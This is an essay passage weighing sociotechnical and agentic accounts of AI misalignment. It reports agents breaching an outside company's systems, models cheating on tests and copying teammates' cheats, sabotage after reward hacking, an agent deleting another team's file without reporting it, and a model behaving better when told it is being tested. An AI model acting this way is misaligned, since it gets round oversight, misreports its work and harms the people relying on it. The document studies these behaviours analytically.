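Salvaggio doesn't deny that such tendencies exist. In September he accused the AI industry of taking a "radical intentionalist" stance, meaning that it treats a model's apparent intentions as the only explanation worth pursuing. He himself uses Dennett's intentional stance to ask what a model is trying to do, and then the design stance to ask where that apparent aim came from. He also criticises people who use only the design stance, because designers set the range of a model's outputs but don't control each one.

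His charge doesn't fit OpenAI's own reports on the breach, which quote the agents' reasoning at length but trace it to faulty tasks, rewards for cheating, training in teamwork and missing safeguards. The reports use both of Dennett's stances, much as Salvaggio recommends.

### What each side would have advised

Before July, someone who thought like Salvaggio would have told OpenAI to remove the impossible puzzles or reward agents for reporting them, and to make sure staff stopped a run when an alarm went off. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist interviewed by Scientific American, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test computers off from the outside world entirely. Someone who thought like Goedecke would have warned that agents might look for one another and cooperate, and would have advised watching for messages between them and keeping records that the agents couldn't alter. Both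 would have wanted a person or a program to read what the agents were writing.

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, says that AI developers had expected an incident like this for a long time, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. That may be true of training a model that never attempts a breach. But engineers have long known how to disconnect a test from the internet, and OpenAI could have done so without settling what the agents were. Disconnection won't help a company whose customers want agents that can use the internet, so that company has to rely more on what the model is disposed to do.

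OpenAI's response drew on both explanations. It rebuilt the compromised systems and began requiring a monitor for tests of its most capable models. It also locked away the internal model and stopped training it, along with models derived from it. OpenAI needed to address both the test and the model because the model had learned to look for ways out, and later models could have found the same weaknesses in the test.

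## Whether the sociotechnical framing can be tested against misalignment

OpenAI could act on both explanations of the Hugging Face breach because each pointed to something its staff could change and then check. Some sociotechnical explanations are less useful because they would fit anything the models had done. People who worry about misalignment therefore complain that the framing rules out the danger by definition.

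If only whole systems of people and machines can act, then it is false that "the AI acted against its makers" in the attack on Hugging Face. The system that attacked included OpenAI's managers and its test as well as its models, so the sentence would mean that one part of the system acted against another, and parts never act. The sentence would still be false if the models had locked the managers out of the company's computers. The premise therefore rules out an AI acting against its makers by definition, whatever the models do.

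This charge applies only to people who won't describe a part of a system separately from the whole. Many STS scholars do describe conflicts inside the systems they study. In Callon's account, scallop larvae belonged to the biologists' alliance and still became "dissidents". The same approach can describe a model whose behaviour departed from what its developers intended. Nguyen and colleagues come close to refusing such descriptions when they attribute a model's outputs entirely to human decisions.

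### A definition, a cause and a piece of advice

People who call AI a sociotechnical system may mean any of three things. The conceptual version is a rule that only the whole system should be described as acting. The causal version is that settings and incentives explain most of AI systems' bad behaviour, and differences between models explain little. The practical version is that changing institutions prevents more harm than changing models.

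No observation could refute the conceptual version, because it is a rule about words and makes no predictions. Its usefulness can still vary with the task. A court deciding who should pay for damage may find it useful to treat a company and its model as one party, but an engineer deciding whether to delete a set of weights has to consider the weights separately.

People can easily switch from one version to another without noticing. Suppose one model disables its monitor in every organisation that runs it, and another model, in the same organisations, never does. The causal version would then fail for this behaviour, and anyone who still said that the organisations did it would be relying on the conceptual version.

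The practical version could be right even if the causal one is wrong. Children with the inherited disease phenylketonuria can't properly break down an amino acid found in most protein, and on an ordinary diet it builds up and damages their brains. A gene sets these children apart, but the standard treatment is a special diet. Similarly, a model's training could be the reason it behaves badly even if the best way to prevent harm is a safeguard outside the model, so showing that the safeguard works doesn't show that the model was sound.

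### Misalignment without the word "agent"

If the danger depended on agentic vocabulary, it would disappear from a description that avoided such words, as the following one tries to. Training produces weights. When a computer runs them, the outputs sometimes lead to a result that the developers and users would reject, such as a deleted database. This may happen much more often in new situations than in tests. When somebody blocks one route to the result, later outputs may lead to it by another. If the computer is connected to enough other machines, the result could be impossible to undo.

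The risk is still there even though this description doesn't mention goals, wishes or agents. The description also leaves out resentment and ambition, but the argument from misaligned goals never depended on them.

The claim about blocked routes is the most important part, and engineers can test it. Suppose 10% of a program's runs end with a deleted database, half of them through a stored password and half through a backup tool, and an engineer removes the password. If nothing else changes, the rate should fall to 5%. If it falls only to 9%, four fifths of the deletions she meant to prevent are happening by another route. She needs to know that fraction whether she calls the program an agent or a component.

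Some evidence of such rerouting comes from Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models a set of hacking puzzles with no warning against cheating, a mild warning or a severe one. The severe warning greatly reduced searches for published solutions. But seven models that hadn't looked for answers in the test's own files without a warning did so under the severe one. Each model tried each puzzle only once under each condition, so chance may account for some of these switches.

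### A cheating teammate

Testing the causal version requires comparing several models across several settings. Let *h*(*m*, *s*) be the probability of harm when model *m* works in setting *s*. The main effect of the setting is how much *h* changes between settings, averaged over the models, and the main effect of the model is how much *h* changes between models, averaged over the settings. The two interact if changing the setting changes *h* more for some models than for others.

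In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) mostly varied the setting. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures probably overstate the neighbours' influence, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, except to the agents beside the planted cheater. In some networks, honest agents also posted warnings, which reduced the number of cheating neighbours and also discouraged cheating in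 other ways. The task mattered too, since no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the second of the two problems.

Other experiments give better evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In one, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which contained either no cheats or one cheat that the automatic check had accepted. The table gives the share of agents that then cheated.

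| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 52 |
| Average | 23% | 80% | 57 |

The main effect of the setting is 57 percentage points, which strongly supports the causal version. One entry in a file made the same model behave very differently. Smaller changes also mattered. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 68%.

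The model and the setting also interact strongly. GPT-4.1 cheated less than GPT-5.6 Terra when the record was clean, but much more once it contained a cheat. A company that tested the two without teammates would have picked GPT-4.1 and got the worse model for teamwork. Neither the model alone nor the setting alone explains that mistake well.

Vaid also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The entry that greatly changed the other models' behavior had no effect on whether this one cheated.

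In the networks, the setting also consisted largely of other copies of the same model. Suppose each new cheater's code reaches six agents, and each copies it with probability *p*. On average, one cheater then produces 6*p* new ones in the next round. If *p* is 10%, each cheater produces 0.6 new ones and the cheating dies out. If *p* is 30%, each produces 1.8, and by the fourth round there are about ten new cheaters. If we ignore overlap between neighbours, a threefold difference in *p* between models becomes an 81-fold difference in new cheaters between groups. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, work out more carefully when cheating grows or fades as it passes between agents. They also found that agents based on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat.

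### Twenty models in the same scenarios

The security company Gray Swan instead varied the model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

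The rates for individual models are imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the top of that range is far below 62.8%, and all the models faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios can't explain the difference.

We can't conclude that the model matters more than the setting by comparing the 62-percentage-point gap between Gray Swan's best and worst models with the 57-point effect of the setting in Vaid's experiment. The two numbers come from different tasks, and each depends on what the researchers chose to vary. In Vaid's results, the three models in the table differ by at most 32.5 points when averaged over the two settings, so the setting, with its 57-point effect, looks more important. If we add a row of zeros for Claude Opus 5.5, the effect of the setting falls to 42.5 points and the largest difference between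 models rises to 70. This reverses the ranking of the two causes, and a harsher setting could reverse it again.

### What a company's choices leave in a model

Models also differ because companies train them differently. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A sociologist could reasonably attribute differences between models to differences between the institutions that made them, including their budgets, deadlines and managers' priorities. But a company's general character can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

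In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the effect of one such choice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks earned high scores. After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on all six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. When they asked it to help with the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

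The researchers then changed the model's instructions to tell it that cheating was acceptable during training. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The effect of cheating on the model's later behaviour apparently depended on whether it counted as breaking a rule.

The result gives STS scholars an excellent example of the importance of social meaning. But it is also what alignment researchers worry about, since the misbehaviour persisted in situations where nobody had rewarded it. Training had built part of its setting into the model, so a customer who received those weights couldn't undo the company's choice by managing its own office well.

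An experiment that holds the model fixed and varies the setting will miss the effects of whatever the company did in training. Comparing finished models will include those effects, but won't show which of the company's many choices produced them.

### Crossing models with organisations

The remedy is to test every combination of several models and several settings. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) did this on a small scale in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, where 12 models played a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers for larger purchases, and those suppliers charged nearly twice as much. When the rule was firmly worded and no fine was mentioned, ten of the models always obeyed it. Adding a small fine and a low chance of an audit cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model treated the fine as a price, while GPT-OSS-120B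 still complied every time.

Okamoto and colleagues also found a setting in which the choice of model hardly mattered. With a more neutrally worded rule and a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when the user mentioned an urgent deadline. When they added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under the same deadline, while DeepSeek V3.2 never did. The causal version seems to fit the results from before the instruction was added, but not the later ones.

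In all these experiments, though, the "setting" is text that the model reads. STS scholars make claims about pay, ownership, rushed managers and weak regulators, and no one has yet tested different models under different versions of those conditions. To do so, researchers would have to assign several models at random to organisations that differed in, for example, whether staff earned bonuses for speed and whether a junior employee could stop a run. They could also include versions of one model trained under different instructions, as Anthropic's researchers did. They could count the results using the method in Efroni's (2026) *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one.

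The main obstacle is recruiting enough organisations. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each kind to distinguish reliably between a 1% and a 2% rate of harm. One company could supply that many in an afternoon, but the results would still cover only that company. Until somebody can recruit dozens, the most practical evidence may come from ordinary business changes. Some companies will replace a model while keeping the same staff and rules, and others will change the rules while keeping the model. If they published their incident records from before and after, outsiders could begin to separate the effects of the model from those of the rules.

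### The chimpanzee that asked for an orange

These comparisons are of little use if researchers mistake ordinary behaviour for misalignment. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to make sentences, but Nim used his longest sequence of signs, 16 in all, to beg for an orange. When Terrace reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

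Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes, lack a proper comparison, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, or describe the results as if the model had a mind. In a study of whether models hack a chess program to avoid losing, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such moves could also just be bad play.

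Summerfield and colleagues also question experiments in which researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down. If the model wavers, the researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking for the same wavering in a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then shown that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the shutdown result is a finding about conflicting instructions.

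This is itself a sociotechnical criticism, since it attributes part of the model's apparent behaviour to the people who designed the test. It comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so nobody can dismiss it as hostility to the subject.

Later research has answered some of this criticism. The UK AI Security Institute has measured cheating by models that nobody had specifically prompted to cheat. Vaid fixed the predictions before each experiment and counted how often agents cheated under different conditions. Reviewers blind to each agent's condition confirmed the cheating, although these reviewers were also language models.

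Cheating counts as scheming only if it is covert. Okamoto and colleagues looked at 6,743 cases in which their purchasing assistants broke the rule, and in 96% of them the assistant mentioned the rule in explaining its choice, so the models were hardly hiding anything. Anthropic (2026) describes simulations in which its researchers searched for serious misconduct by models from six developers. Such a search can establish that this misconduct happens, but not how common it is in ordinary use, so some of the criticism still stands.

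### Capability and power

The best-known defence of the practical version is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without controlling it. They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from its ability to change the world around it (its power). A system becomes powerful only if people give it access and authority, or fail to stop it getting them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people can let capabilities grow and focus on limiting power, through restricted permissions, monitoring, and switches that cut a system off when something goes wrong.

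They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe by training alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the theft. This argument is persuasive for misuse, where the harm depends on facts missing from the model's input, but less so for a coding agent that finds a password and deletes a database, since its input may include the relevant facts.

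Unlike the conceptual version, this argument could turn out to be wrong. It holds only if the restrictions keep working as models improve, including when a model's outputs tend to get around them, and if companies keep the restrictions in place when a competitor drops them. Researchers could study the first condition by putting successive models behind the same restrictions and recording how often each one gets past them.

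*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, predicts that the restrictions will fail. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. If that happens, a restriction that had held for ten generations of models might fail suddenly, so a good record today would be only modest reassurance. But a good record is still evidence, and a forecast can't cancel it entirely. The forecast is also testable because it has a deadline.

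*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from the gradual spread of AI, because something can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. That is a fair point about history, but a regulator can check whether a restriction works without first settling whether AI is normal.

Institutions can also act by choosing a model. A company that used Gemini 3.8 Flash could change the model's permissions, its staff's incentives and its review process, or switch to a model that cheated far less in Gray Swan's scenarios. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that "model selection is itself a governance decision". If so, institutions can't choose well without evidence about what individual models tend to do.

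### What would count against the agentic framing

The agentic framing also has an untestable version, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. If a model deletes a database, a proponent can say it wanted the database gone, and if it leaves the database alone, they can say it is waiting for a better moment. Someone who treats cheating as misalignment and honesty as concealment can't learn from a test whether a model is misaligned.

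Concealment is a real possibility, but researchers can test for it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than about a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the line had made no difference to either model, that would have been some evidence against concealment.

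To be testable, the agentic framing has to make predictions that could turn out to be false. It predicts that a misaligned model will often find another route to a result when people block the first, and that its tendencies will carry over from one setting to the next. The evidence for the second prediction is mixed so far. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record after they had seen an accepted cheat, and 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh copy of the model took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the tendency came from the conversation and didn't carry over to the new copy. In Anthropic's 2025 study, by contrast, the tendency was in the weights and would have persisted in new conversations.

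The sociotechnical framing doesn't predict that more capable models will cheat more often. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model could solve honestly and how often it tried to cheat. Defenders of the argument from misaligned goals can accept this result, because they hold that intelligence and goals are independent. They claim only that a misaligned model does more damage if it is capable.

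The case for expecting misalignment would be seriously weakened if several more generations of models worked for months at a time with real access to computers and money, and almost never found a way around a barrier, even when nothing suggested that anyone was watching. Its proponents might reply that alignment research had solved the problem. To check that, researchers would need to train some models without those alignment methods, under strict containment, and see whether they behaved worse.

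## Whether this field is the relevant expertise on AI outcomes

Comparing the same models in different organisations would require people who understand model training and people who understand workplaces. Some STS scholars make the larger claim that their field is the relevant expertise on how AI will turn out. They argue that the outcome depends on who adopts a system, how their organisation changes around it and what regulators allow. STS scholars have studied such things for about fifty years and most AI engineers haven't, so on this view engineers' forecasts about jobs or catastrophe deserve no special weight.

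Radiology provides some evidence for this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outdo them within five years. By 2025 software could match radiologists on many narrow tasks, but American hospitals were still hiring them. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and regulators and insurers had rarely let software read scans alone. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work.

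Kroll and colleagues likewise criticise people who assume AI is so new that they have to invent safety from scratch. Sociologists already had a theory of accidents in complex systems, and it applies to systems that contain AI.

### Five traps for software designers

The best-known application of STS to machine learning is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which criticises attempts to build fair algorithms. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps it leads to, mostly using the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date.

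The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose software designed to treat Black and white defendants equally recommends jail for 30% of each group. If judges release a third of the white defendants it flags but only a tenth of the Black ones, the court still jails 27% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they expect a tool to work the same way in a new setting. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, where the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. The formalism trap is expecting mathematics to settle what "fair" means. Journalists at ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its makers called it fair because it was equally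 accurate for each group, and no calculation can show which measure matters more.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness may start to give dangerousness more weight than rehabilitation, which has no score. The solutionism trap is failing to consider whether the best remedy would involve software at all.

Selbst and colleagues give practical advice, and an engineer could check a project against all five of the traps they describe. The advice applies only partly to misalignment. They regard fairness as a property of courts and employers and think it is a mistake to attribute fairness to software alone, but a tendency to evade a monitor can belong to the model itself.

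### Sheep farmers and physicists

Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, developed a theory of who counts as an expert. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they complain that colleagues in science studies had shown how much people without scientific qualifications can know, but couldn't say where expertise stops. They treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, with or without a certificate. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss the work fluently with people who do it without being able to do it oneself.

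Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested his own knowledge of the subject. He and a physicist each answered seven questions about it, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins's were.

Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how water moved on the hills, and they had lived beside the Sellafield nuclear site for decades, but government scientists took little notice of them. In one trial, the scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might absorb the radioactive caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later gave up the trial.

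In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise. Two groups can combine what they know even if only one learns the other's language, so the scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers. Nurses and teachers who work with AI every day may be in the farmers' position.

Collins and Evans also treat scientists as ordinary citizens on questions outside their specialism. By that rule, an AI engineer has no special authority on unemployment, and a sociologist who has studied hospitals has none on what training does to a model.

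### Who chooses the question

Skill alone doesn't make someone a relevant expert. An experienced astrologer has skills that most people lack, but nobody should consult one about radiation. Collins and Evans say that people must decide which fields are relevant before deciding who is an expert within them, but they admit to having almost nothing to say about how to choose the fields. Their theory therefore can't establish that STS is the right field to consult about AI.

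Other STS scholars criticised the theory on roughly this point. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that people's framing of an issue is political and affects which expertise seems relevant. She also argued that citizens take part in technical decisions to hold experts to account, which doesn't require them to be experts. Wynne, whose study of Cumbrian sheep farmers Collins and Evans had used as an example, complained that they took the question as given. In Cumbria, officials asked how much caesium was in the sheep, but many farmers also wanted to know how much of it had come from Sellafield and whether the authorities were hiding something. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting from "core-sets", the small groups of specialists whose research bears directly on a controversy.

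A critic could also cite what Collins and Evans call the "expert's regress", the idea that we can identify the real experts only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments can't wait that long. This is a good reply for AI, because a disaster could happen before a government has chosen the advisers who were supposed to prevent it.

Jasanoff and Wynne are right that whoever picks the question largely picks the experts. A government that asks "Could an AI system escape control?" will turn to engineers, and one that asks "Who will profit from AI?" will turn to economists and sociologists. But choosing the question doesn't determine the answer, just as the caesium level in a particular sheep didn't depend on who had asked about it. Jasanoff's point about accountability is a reason to listen to the public, but it doesn't show that sociologists know what will happen.

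### What each side can answer

AI researchers can find out whether a model hides its cheating from a monitor. Sociologists of organisations are better placed to judge whether staff will switch the monitor off when it slows them down. Researchers would need both kinds of knowledge to learn how bonuses for speed affect what a company trains into its models. Nobody has contributory expertise on whether a model several generations from now would resist shutdown, because no such model exists to study. AI researchers come closest, since they can study its predecessors.

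Many people on each side lack even interactional expertise in the other's subject. Selbst and colleagues criticised fairness researchers for offering guarantees about courts without considering what judges do. Critics who respond to fears of misalignment by denying that machines are conscious haven't understood the argument, and Field's survey suggests that many AI experts don't know it well either.

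Company secrecy makes the problem worse. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) suggest that people improve language models partly by inserting corrections "by hand", including adjustments "of a kind we can only guess at". Thorne is a computer scientist and Collins has passed for a physicist, so they are unusually well equipped to learn a technical field. But Collins learned physics by spending years with physicists, and few sociologists can do the same inside an AI company.

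Collins's test could show who is qualified to comment. AI researchers would try to tell a sociologist's answers about training models from a colleague's, and sociologists would try to tell an engineer's answers about organisations from a colleague's. Anyone whose answers the judges couldn't pick out in either test would be a good choice to advise a government.

### BACON and the invariant subspace problem

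The field's past claims about AI are another way to judge its expertise. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued that computers had refuted the strong programme, Bloor's plan for explaining scientific beliefs by their causes, including social ones. His evidence included BACON, a series of programs by Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and others that found laws in tables of data. Slezak reasoned that if BACON could discover Kepler's third law of planetary motion without colleagues, a career or politics, social causes weren't needed to explain scientific discoveries.

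BACON's main rules were to divide one quantity by the other if the two rise together, to multiply them if one rises while the other falls, and to stop when the result is constant. The table applies these rules to each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to orbit, *P*, in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
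| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so BACON divides them to get *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies it by distance to get *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies the two to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

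Collins replied that people had done the difficult part by choosing and cleaning the data and recognising the result as a law. The programmers gave BACON the right two quantities to compare, which Kepler had to work out himself. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, later compared the claims made for the program with the history of Kepler's law and of the sine law of refraction. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued that "discovery" is a status a community gives to a finding, and BACON had only found old laws again. Bloor answered that the strong programme had never denied that individuals reason. This defends the programme only as the modest claim that social causes are among the causes of scientific belief.

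In December 2026 a Claude model solved a much harder problem, the invariant subspace problem. It concerns operators, which move the points of a space according to a linear rule. Spinning a globe, for example, leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly keep some smaller, nonzero closed subspace within itself. The model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors ran the formal proof through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it.

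Two of the old replies no longer work, because the counterexample was new and nobody had given the model a table containing the answer. But the result doesn't make Slezak's argument succeed either. Unlike BACON, Claude found something new, but it wasn't isolated from society as BACON was, because it had trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A sociologist can fairly say that the model learned its mathematics from a community, but so did every human mathematician, and we still credit them with their proofs.

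Brannigan's point about status holds up better. For a different announcement in November, the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a human mathematician helped by Claude. In December, Anthropic credited a model. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reported that the machine check had succeeded and that the scientific community had yet to give its judgment. Mathematicians will decide whom to credit and whether to teach the proof, but their opinion of it doesn't affect whether the operator has an invariant subspace.

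A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to check that it is the conclusion the mathematicians wanted. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. For the invariant subspace problem, the auditors compared the formal statement with the original question and found that they matched. STS scholars are right to expect that people will still have this kind of work to do, though reading a statement is much easier than finding the proof.

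### What Collins said machines couldn't do

Collins has made some of the field's clearest claims about the limits of AI. They came from his research in the 1970s on scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. Nobody he studied built a working one from written sources alone. One wire had to be short, and people who had spent time with a successful group copied its layout, sometimes without knowing why the wire's length mattered. Collins calls this kind of knowledge tacit, and thinks people acquire it by living and working with others.

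In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Harry Collins argued that computers don't belong to a society and so can take over only what people do in a machine-like way, while users supply the rest. For example, a calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and its user knows to say "about 175". The argument accurately described a limit of the "expert systems" of the time, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. These programs had trouble whenever a case called for something the specialists hadn't put into words.

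In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, pass a severe Turing test and have full human-like intelligence unless it was fully embedded in human society. He also argued that incremental progress with existing techniques wouldn't be enough. One of his tests was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right. By 2019, language models were getting about 90%.

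In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and 73% of the time they took the model for the person. Collins could reply that a severe test would last longer and use expert judges. It is harder for him to dismiss the fact that language models now write fluently in dozens of languages, because he had argued that a computer could not be fluent without full membership of society and that training on text was not enough to make it a member.

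He had hedged in the 2018 book, however, saying that contact with the internet has solved AI's problem with social context "to some extent" (quoted in Marres and Sormani 2023, *Testing 'AI'*). Noortje Marres thinks he conceded too much. In her view, he reduces context to earlier text and images and leaves out bodies, materials and the presence of other people. She gives the example of a delivery robot that drove into a crime scene. Her objection is a good one for robots, but it applies less to coding agents, because much of their context is text.

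Collins (2024) revises his critique in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepting that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs. He argues that they still lack "primary socialisation", in which small children learn from their families that words have stable meanings and that some statements are true. He uses this to explain why ChatGPT, when asked who he was, listed six books as his, although one apparently didn't exist and two were altered versions of other people's books. He also allows that future models might acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation through speech and vision.

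Two years later, Collins and Thorne described the success of language models as partly a "triumph of sociology of knowledge". The claim has some merit, because sociologists had said that knowledge belongs to communities, and programs that learned from a community's writing did far better than programs built from rules. But Collins hadn't predicted that machines would get this far by reading, and explaining a success afterwards is easier than predicting it.

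Collins and Thorne also say that models only seem to be getting cleverer. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, and about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections by developers. That may be true of one much-discussed puzzle, but it can't explain the invariant subspace proof, because nobody had written the answer down.

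In the same paper, which a journal accepted in February 2026, Collins and Thorne rate language models at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. The December proof contradicts the second claim. Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress means solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there. They could place formal mathematics in this category, since its rules are fixed. But they also say that hypernormal science doesn't need creativity, which would be an odd claim about a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

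### A record with few dates in it

STS scholars seldom say when something will happen or how likely it is, so their record is hard to score. They were right that automation would keep depending on hidden labour, and that complex systems would fail in ways their designers hadn't foreseen. *Don’t forget the social in sociotechnical*, an event notice from Science, Technology and Innovation Studies at the University of Edinburgh, says that researchers had known for decades about the problems language models are likely to cause. That is probably true of many of these problems. But a field that warns of many harms will be right about some of them, and nobody seems to have counted the warnings that did not come true.

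Scholars in this field have reasons for not predicting dates. Collins and Thorne call themselves "analysts not prophets", and joke that human-like AI always stays the same number of years away. Selbst and colleagues doubt that anyone can model how politics will change. Case studies also suggest that the same technology can have different effects in different places. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched two similar hospitals introduce CT scanners and found that they came to divide authority between radiologists and technicians differently.

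These are good reasons to be uncertain, but a probability can express uncertainty. If a scanner could lead to either of two arrangements, a sociologist can give each a 50% chance. Someone who says a machine will never do something is also making a forecast, one that covers every future date.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a sociologist in 2018 had given a 10% chance that computers would write fluent English by 2025, the score would be (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. One bad score proves little, but with fifty forecasts from each side, including Hinton's prediction about radiologists on the engineers' side, we could begin to compare sociologists with engineers.

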